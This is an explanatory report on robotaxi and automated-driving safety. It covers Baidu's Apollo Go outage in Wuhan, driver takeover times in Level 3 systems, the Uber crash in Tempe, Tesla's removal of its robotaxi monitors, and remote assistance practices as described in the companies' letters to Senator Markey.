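Police in Wuhan started getting calls about Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Several rear-end collisions followed. Police and company staff went from car to car to get passengers out, finishing in the early hours, and towed the cars away. The police reported no injuries.

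Lu Guanggu, a passenger on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, told Wang in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app kept showing the trip as active, nobody answered his calls to customer service, and after half an hour a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. If his account is right, the car could still drive but lacked an instruction or permission that it might not have needed.

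#### What the authorities and Baidu have said

In their statement of 1 April, the police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause and said that the investigation was continuing. The next day an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return. The report adds that by early September Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

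Most claims of a cloud failure come from outside the investigation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the lost link triggered a programmed stop in place, but it cites no official source. A later news item, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), also calls it a cloud system fault. The recorded message and Lu's account fit this explanation, but they fit a bad software update or a wrong command from a working server about as well, and those need different remedies. Until someone publishes the cause, other operators can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

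#### The permit pause and the return to service

On 14 April three ministries told local authorities across China to inspect their road-testing programmes and correct any problems, as Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cited unnamed people who said China had stopped issuing new Level 4 permits. Companies could not add robotaxis, start test projects or enter new cities. The ministries did not comment. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, but the pause prompted by Baidu's outage also kept them from expanding.

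The pause eased in July. The developer Momenta announced a Shenzhen test permit on 21 July, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, reported that the pause had lasted nearly three months and that the new permits covered only tests, which each city allowed after its own safety review. Xpeng's October permit went beyond testing and allowed it to carry paying passengers, according to China Economic Review.

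Apollo Go resumed service sooner in other cities than in Wuhan. By late June it was running normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, while the app showed no available cars in Wuhan, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. In early August people could order cars again in three Wuhan districts, though FintecDaily found that some customers in one of those districts waited a long time without getting one. Yet in November Wuhan's authorities told residents that Apollo Go was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased commercial return, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The August rides may have been a limited trial, but the full service had still not returned eight months after the outage.

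### How far to depend on the network

A robotaxi uses its network link to receive trip assignments and road closure notices, request remote advice and connect passengers to staff. It shouldn't need the link to steer, brake or find somewhere to stop.

One argument for stopping soon after the link drops is that the car can't ask for help, and the company can't call it back if it starts doing something dangerous. But links drop often, in tunnels for example, and when a server or mobile network fails, many cars lose contact together. If they all stop soon afterwards, they can block a ring road, even though stopping is cautious for each car on its own.

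A car that loses its remote link can respond in stages, depending on how long the link has been down. It might ignore a gap of up to ten seconds. After that, it could accept no new passengers and avoid routes where it is likely to need advice. After two minutes, it would head for a stopping place stored in its memory. At 30 km/h, a place three kilometres away takes six minutes to reach. The company has to assign these places in advance, because cars without a link can't coordinate and might otherwise all head for the same lay-by. Each car also needs a second choice in case the first is occupied.

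A car can also depend on its remote link to restart. If it needs a person's approval before it moves again, losing the link turns a brief stop into a long one. The Cruise crash showed why requiring approval makes sense after a collision. It's hard to see what approval adds when a car has lost its connection but every sensor works and the road ahead is clear. China's new mandatory standard will regulate such stops from July 2027. 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) dates the standard to July 2026, and 王 reports that its final draft barred an ADS from relying on remote assistance to drive.

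### Keeping one fault from stopping the fleet

If a hundred vehicles break down in one evening, there won't be enough recovery crews to reach them all promptly. Ten crews, each taking half an hour per vehicle, would need five hours to clear them all. The same hundred breakdowns spread over a year would only be a nuisance, but the average failure rate for the year would be identical, so a company that tracks only the average won't see the danger.

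The usual defence against bad software is to release it in stages. If an update that makes cars stop after about an hour goes to 10 cars out of 1,000 for the first day, only those 10 stop before the company withdraws it. Maps, settings and security certificates should also be released in stages, because they can stop a car just as effectively as new code. Staging won't catch a fault triggered by a particular date, or by an event outside the fleet such as the power cut that left Waymo cars blocking San Francisco streets in December 2025.

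Companies can also divide the fleet into groups with separate servers. If 1,000 cars run in five equal groups, one server failure affects 200 of them, provided the groups don't share a database or login service. Connecting each car to two mobile networks similarly limits the effect of a network failure. Neither measure protects against a bug that every car carries, so the cars' default response matters most. If they all pull off the road when something goes wrong, a common fault fills lay-bys and side streets, but traffic keeps moving.

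The company needs a command that stops the whole fleet, for instance if it discovers that the brakes are defective. But a mistaken command could have the same effect as the Wuhan outage. Requiring two people to approve the command, and having cars drive to a stopping place unless it says otherwise, would reduce that risk but would add some delay.

### Getting passengers out and getting them help

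In Wuhan the doors opened, according to the traffic officer cited by Reuters, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Lu stayed in his car for the same reason. Staying in the car risks a collision from behind, but a passenger who gets out on an elevated road may have nowhere to stand.

Whether passengers should get out depends largely on where the car stops. If it stops against the outer wall with a door on the side away from traffic, they at least have a chance to get out without stepping into a live lane. If it stops in the middle lane, staying belted in is probably safer until police have slowed the traffic. The instructions to passengers therefore have to match the car's position, and they have to be true. According to FintecDaily, one passenger told Chinese media that the screen displayed a message to stay in the car with the seat belt on and that staff would arrive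 in about five minutes, but nobody had come ten minutes later.

Accounts of the emergency button conflict. That passenger reached an agent within about 20 seconds, who said he could get out. TechNode reports that the buttons failed, and 凤凰网 quotes a passenger who said the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls and that it took more than 20 calls to customer service to get through. Overloaded phone lines or a patchy network would explain the difference. In either case, the emergency call should use a separate connection from the one the car uses for driving, and it should pass to the public emergency service if the company doesn't answer within, say, 30 seconds. The screen should also show the road name, direction and nearest marker post, because a passenger on a viaduct at night may not be able to tell the police where the car is.

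王 describes new safety cards in the cars that returned to service, showing passengers where to find the emergency release handle and the hammer for breaking a window. FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go updated its terms of use in August to list network failures, power failures and hacking among the known risks that customers accept when they order a car. The release handle is the more useful of the two, as long as it works by hand when the car has no power.

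## Relying on a person in the vehicle to take over

An automated car that can no longer drive itself does not have to stop if someone in the driver's seat can take over. This works reasonably well when the automated driving system (ADS) detects in advance that a person will need to take over and keeps driving until they are ready, but badly when the person has to notice a software mistake without any warning.

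People in the driver's seat do one of three jobs. Some supervise a Level 2 feature, some wait for takeover requests from a Level 3 system, and safety drivers watch unfinished software for whole shifts.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads a phone. The car issues a takeover request 10 seconds before it reaches a closed lane, and it will cover 361 metres in that time. The times below are illustrative.

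| Step | What the driver does | Time since the request | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the chime | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| Look | Raises their eyes to the road | 1.5 s | 54 m |
| Understand | Finds the closed lane and the cars alongside | 3 s | 108 m |
| Decide | Chooses to brake instead of changing lanes | 4 s | 144 m |
| Act | Drops the phone, takes the wheel and brakes | 6 s | 217 m |
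| Stabilise | Settles the car's speed and position | 15 s or more | Past the closure, unless the car has stopped |

This driver has 144 metres left and can stop by braking firmly, at 4.5 metres per second squared. A driver who starts braking after three seconds needs only 2.6, while one who waits eight seconds needs 9, which is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road. If a wet road allows only 6, the driver must start braking within seven seconds.

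The steps in taking over overlap in practice. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the scene, and so respond quickly but wrongly. Steadying the car takes longest. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of the steering.

A 10-second warning is also possible only if the ADS can identify the problem 10 seconds ahead. Sensors that detect an obstacle at 200 metres give 5.5 seconds at this speed. Takeover requests therefore suit limits that the car can look up, such as the end of a mapped motorway or a published closure. If a mattress has fallen off a lorry, the ADS itself has to brake or steer.

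### How long people take in experiments

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the request to take over, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Across the 520 results reported for different groups and conditions, take-over time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

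Comparisons within the same study show what makes people slower or faster:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a screen without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

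The results for closed eyes, traffic and sound each rest on five studies or fewer. People with more time available respond later, by 1.35 seconds on average, partly because they can wait. A short average response time can therefore be a sign of time pressure rather than readiness. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In another, participants with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich found in 2013 that drivers with five seconds reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but generally handled the situation worse.

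Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, and only five studies used real cars. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. People take over about one second faster on their second attempt than on their first, so an owner whose first real request to take over comes after months of uneventful driving may well be slower than the averages suggest.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

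A car maker has to plan for drivers who respond late, and the average takeover time gives little information about them. Suppose that takeover times for two imaginary warning designs follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. On the wet road described above, a driver who needs more than seven seconds to take over is too late.

| Design | Mean | Standard deviation | Share slower than 7 s |
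|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.28%, or 1 in 360 |
| B | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | 3.5%, or 1 in 29 |

Drivers respond faster on average with design B, but about twelve times as many respond too late. If 100,000 cars each issue one takeover request a week, about 280 drivers a week respond too late with design A and about 3,500 with design B.

Small experiments can easily miss late drivers. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants, and with design B, about half of experiments that size would not include a single late driver. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times can be much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In the meta-analysis, conditions with longer means also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82).

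No warning sound will wake every sleeping driver or get a response from someone incapacitated by a stroke. A Level 3 car must therefore be able to stop safely when nobody responds. The person in the driver's seat is useful mainly for avoiding unnecessary stops.

### Why attention fades

Supervising is harder than responding to a request, because the person has to keep looking for something that almost never happens. Psychologists call the ability to do this vigilance. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer and report its occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more after the first half hour.

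In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the parts that designers could not automate. Those parts include watching for failures, which people do poorly, and taking over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Operators lose that skill because the machine does the routine work that would have given them practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

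Suppose a safety driver has to take over from the software once every 10,000 miles, and the car averages 25 mph. A driver who spends 40 hours a week on the road faces one emergency every ten weeks. If engineers make these emergencies ten times rarer, the gap grows to about two years. The car is safer in most respects, but the driver has almost no reason to expect trouble on any particular day.

### What a camera can and cannot check

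Car makers used to check on Level 2 drivers mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. Many now point a camera at the driver's face as well. In a 2022 road test of four cars, the American Automobile Association found that cameras prompted distracted drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average than steering sensors did.

Reminders change behaviour, though not always in the intended way. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a study of 14 people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a warning stopped. Fewer serious warnings can therefore mean that drivers have learned how the warning system works, rather than that they are paying more attention to the road.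 The car detected the driver's hands through steering forces, so the study does not show that people would adapt to a camera in the same way.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, requires Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, issue warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. It acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver can look at a pedestrian while thinking about something else, and the camera will still record eyes on the road. The regulation also warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it improves, and discourages marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

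Supporters of supervised automation reply that it should be compared with ordinary drivers, who also get tired and look at their phones. A system that holds its lane and keeps its distance can reduce the driver's workload, and the driver and the system can each cover some of the other's lapses. Tesla claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, disputes this. It counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway and 536 on it with Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% and 160% from the year before, and argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven.

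Neither figure is conclusive. Crash counts rise when people drive more, and the mix of roads has shifted towards cities. Tesla's ratio can reflect newer cars, easier roads or the kind of people who buy Teslas. In 2024, Insurance Institute studies of Nissan and BMW cars found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that simpler safety features already prevented. The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. With that feature, a person drives and a machine watches for mistakes, so boredom doesn't affect the monitoring.

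### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

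#### What the software detected

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. It had time to stop, but its software kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
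| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of them stationary, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely encountered them.

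The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, so that the car would not brake violently for a false alarm. The safety driver was supposed to act during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. At 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

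#### What the safety driver was doing

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity.

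The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

#### What Uber had removed

Uber's system switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. The two radar systems used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

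About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars. That person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, which then became the driver's job. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars. The change also left the driver without a colleague who could have watched the road and might have objected to the phone.

A camera already faced the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. They still caught 18 safety drivers using phones in the ten months to February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, but did not see this as a reason to check all drivers more often.

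The NTSB found that the safety driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and precautions against complacency contributed to it. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. I think the design decisions are the more useful lesson for other developers.

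Uber had relied on an attentive driver to justify weakening its other safeguards, but the driver was the safeguard most likely to fail without anyone noticing.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second delay and initially tested at no more than 25 mph.

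### Level 3 on the road

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, the main type of Level 3 system. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The United Nations treaty list shows 57 parties to the regulation.

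The regulation addresses drivers who are slow to take over. The ADS keeps driving after it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, it must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but ordinarily no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It must also keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake enough to respond, using signs such as blinking, movement or use of the controls. Any film playing on the car's own screen must stop when the request begins. A film on the driver's phone can keep playing, and handheld devices slow drivers' responses the most.

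Few people can use such a system. Mercedes-Benz sold one that worked at up to 95 km/h on motorways in Germany and at up to 40 mph in California and Nevada. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving it out of the updated S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Besides approval under Regulation 157, Great Britain requires a vehicle to be on its own list of those that legally count as self-driving, which the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes. The United States has no federal approval for Level 3, so car makers deal with individual states.

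China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for fast roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Volkswagen's permit in Hefei covers only road tests. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's national standards will add detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 and more user training to prevent misuse.

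The safety rules make Level 3 systems commercially difficult. A Level 3 system must be able to handle almost everything without help for at least 10 seconds and then stop by itself, so it needs much of the equipment of a Level 4 car. Yet the buyer can look away only on certain roads, often at modest speeds. A Level 2 system costs less and works in more places, but the driver has the harder job of supervising it constantly.

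### Tesla takes its monitors out

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. This monitor could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals, so could do less than a safety driver. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the removal of the monitors in January 2026, but the change was slow. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them.

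Tesla told investors in July that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Six weeks later the total had reached one million miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Even if "notable" included every injury crash, having none in 380,000 miles would be compatible with a true rate of about one injury crash every 127,000 miles. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars, so a person may still take over when the driver's seat is empty.

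A company can be ready to remove the driver in one city but not in another. By November, Tesla was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had supervising drivers because of California's rules. The Cybercab normally has no steering wheel or pedals, but around Detroit Tesla was testing about two dozen with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*.

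### When to empty the seat

Whether someone must stay in the driver's seat should depend on what the car does without human help. The company can test this on a closed track by introducing faults and leaving the controls alone. If the car needs a person's help to reach a minimal risk condition after any foreseeable fault, or when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the seat should stay occupied.

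Engineers should review every intervention on public roads and simulate what would have happened without it, because a safety driver who brakes early may have prevented a crash or interrupted a safe manoeuvre. To be 95% confident that the car alone would cause no more than one injury crash per million miles, a company needs about three million miles in which no such crash occurred and no intervention prevented one. If a large software update changes how the car drives, some of those miles no longer count.

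The company also has to reassign the safety driver's other work. Someone else must talk to the police, help a passenger who falls ill, check for damage after a bump and move a stranded car. These jobs are easy to forget because a safety driver does them without anyone writing them down.

Removing people in stages limits the harm a mistake can do. The company might start with employees as passengers, on quiet roads in daylight, and add night driving or faster roads only after separate evidence for each. It should decide beforehand what would put the safety driver back, such as a serious crash, a new kind of failure or a major hardware change. Until the safety driver is removed, that person needs short shifts, either a second person or live monitoring, and a car that brakes for pedestrians even when nobody is watching.

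## Designing and staffing remote assistance

After a company takes the safety driver out of its cars, staff in an operations centre, sometimes on another continent, can help when the software cannot interpret a scene. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from letters that seven American companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes staff who advise the truck developer's vehicles but cannot drive them. Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility described much the same arrangement. Tesla also allows its staff to drive the cars remotely at low speed.

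### From the question to the answer

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a lorry unloading in a narrow street. The automated driving system (ADS) has found a path around it, but this crosses the centre line, so the ADS sends a request with its camera pictures and the proposed path. At Waymo, software sends the request to an available agent who has passed a test for that kind of question. Some requests are only about whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while others are about finding a path around an obstacle. A separate team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing.

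The agent has probably never seen the street and must understand it from a screen. Zoox's staff can see what the ADS detects and its planned next move. Motional's staff can use the outside cameras and sensors but can't see the cabin. The agent then approves the path or suggests another.

The ADS keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent. Waymo wrote in its letter that the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers, for instance because the lorry drives off. The ADS therefore often requests help before it is stuck. This saves time on an ordinary day, but on a busy day agents can waste time on requests that no longer matter, unless the software removes them from the queue.

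When the answer arrives, the ADS checks it against the current scene. In one case that Waymo describes, the car held off following the path an agent suggested because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed a way to rejoin the lane, and the car followed it.

The companies also have to plan for cases where a vehicle gets no response from remote staff. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the freeway by themselves, and Waymo's cars look for a place to stop if the connection is too poor. If remote advice cannot solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

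Remote staff have a different job after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, causing minor injuries, and then stopped in its lane. The NTSB records that an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A person was involved before the car moved again, but Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation. Given the Cruise crash in San Francisco, that design needs a very reliable check that nobody is under the car.

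### What a delay costs

Waymo's median one-way delay in February 2026 was about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Someone steering a car remotely from abroad would see the road 250 milliseconds late, by which time a car at 30 mph would have travelled 3.4 metres. Each command would take another 250 milliseconds to arrive. The last column below adds a one-second reaction time and braking at 4 metres per second squared.

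| Speed | Travel in 250 ms | Travel in 500 ms | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | 9 m |
| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 6.7 m | 43 m |

Delay also makes steering unstable, because the remote driver corrects an error that has already changed and then has to correct again. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for advice.

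While a stopped car waits for advice, other road users keep moving. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second covers 1.25 metres during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, and 50 metres in the ten seconds an agent might need to look and answer. The agent's response time therefore matters far more than the network delay, and the best protection against an outdated answer is the check that the ADS makes just before the car moves.

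Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for police or a recovery crew. The low speed makes the argument plausible, but Tesla gave Markey no figures for delay. At 10 mph, a car would travel about 9 metres during a two-second delay, which is a long way beside a pedestrian.

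Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can make the car creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey. Such tools exist because a car that can reject agents' suggestions can reject every one they make. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post about the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars may not have accepted any suggestion the agents could make.

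### What the companies told Senator Markey

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. On delays, they gave Markey's office a mixture of figures:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American staff | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
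| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Each company sets its own safety threshold, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded, but the differences matter little for cars that only receive advice from remote staff. The office also objected that Waymo alone uses overseas staff. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence instead of an American one.

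Waymo replied that distance matters less than the route through the network, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office pointed out that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer. The licences seem the more serious concern, because an agent who advises on a junction or a school bus has to know the local law. Waymo says it trains overseas agents in local road rules, retests all agents every six months and keeps emergencies for its American team. In 2025 it also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against the industry's own guidance.

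The companies gave several reasons for keeping their request rates secret. Waymo called them trade secrets and said that the raw number is a poor measure of how well the ADS drives. May Mobility argued that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. These figures are shares of all interactions, so the request rate can't be calculated from them.

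May Mobility is right that comparing cars by how often they ask for help would make a car that asks early out of caution look worse than one that asks only when it is already blocking the road. A regulator could avoid this by counting stops instead of requests. California's utilities commission already defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

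Waymo's published figures imply an upper limit on how much help its cars get. About 70 agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, while the fleet drives more than four million miles. Even if the agents were always busy, that would be less than 11 seconds of agent time per mile. If we assume each answer takes 40 seconds, the cars could receive at most about one answer every four miles.

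The engineer Philip Koopman rejects the companies' distinction between assistants and drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. The distinction does affect how much delay is acceptable, since someone who only gives advice does not have to react in time to prevent a collision. But Koopman's test is better for safety, because wrong advice can cause a crash even when the ADS is doing all the steering.

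Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, how they qualify, how long signals may take and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Austin, January 2026

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car wrongly passed a stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. The Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. According to the NTSB, three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane, and the Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on and the car behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus illegally to six.

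Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to explain the error. The agent was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them too. The agent may have had a poor view or inferred from the passing cars that the bus wasn't loading. The question may also have been confusing, because "No" could mean that this was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions, each with "cannot tell" as an option, would be clearer.

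The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Talk 1370 reported that the agency has since expanded its investigation to include another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

#### When an answer should outweigh the car's caution

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is believable when the ADS has its own evidence of the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path, but much less so when it needs the agent to interpret what it has detected. The car in Austin requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had little evidence for checking the agent's answer.

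A calculation shows how much weight one answer deserves. Suppose the software puts the probability that the bus has active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. After a "No", they fall to

9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 1 to 11,

which still leaves a one in 12 chance that children are boarding. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer would have left a chance of one in 100. A second agent who independently answers "No" cuts the first figure to about one in 1,100, but two people who look at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

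The acceptable risk depends on the consequences of a mistake and of waiting. Waiting for a school bus usually takes a minute or so, but passing it wrongly could kill a child. I would let a single answer from a remote assistant make the car more cautious at any time, but let it make the car less cautious only when the sensors could catch a mistake in time.

| Question | Can the ADS catch a wrong "go"? | What it should need |
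|---|---|---|
| May the car cross the centre line to pass a lorry? | Yes, by detecting oncoming traffic | One answer |
| Is that an empty bag? | Partly, from its size and movement | One answer, then low speed |
| Is this traffic signal dark? | Usually, from its cameras and the way other cars take turns | One answer, or none |
| Has the school bus finished loading? | Perhaps not until a child steps out | Folded stop arms, or two agents |

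Under the last rule, the Austin car would have stayed where it was while its cameras detected the stop arms. But the rule will sometimes make a car wait behind a broken-down bus whose arms are stuck out, until a senior agent resolves the problem.

### San Francisco, December 2025

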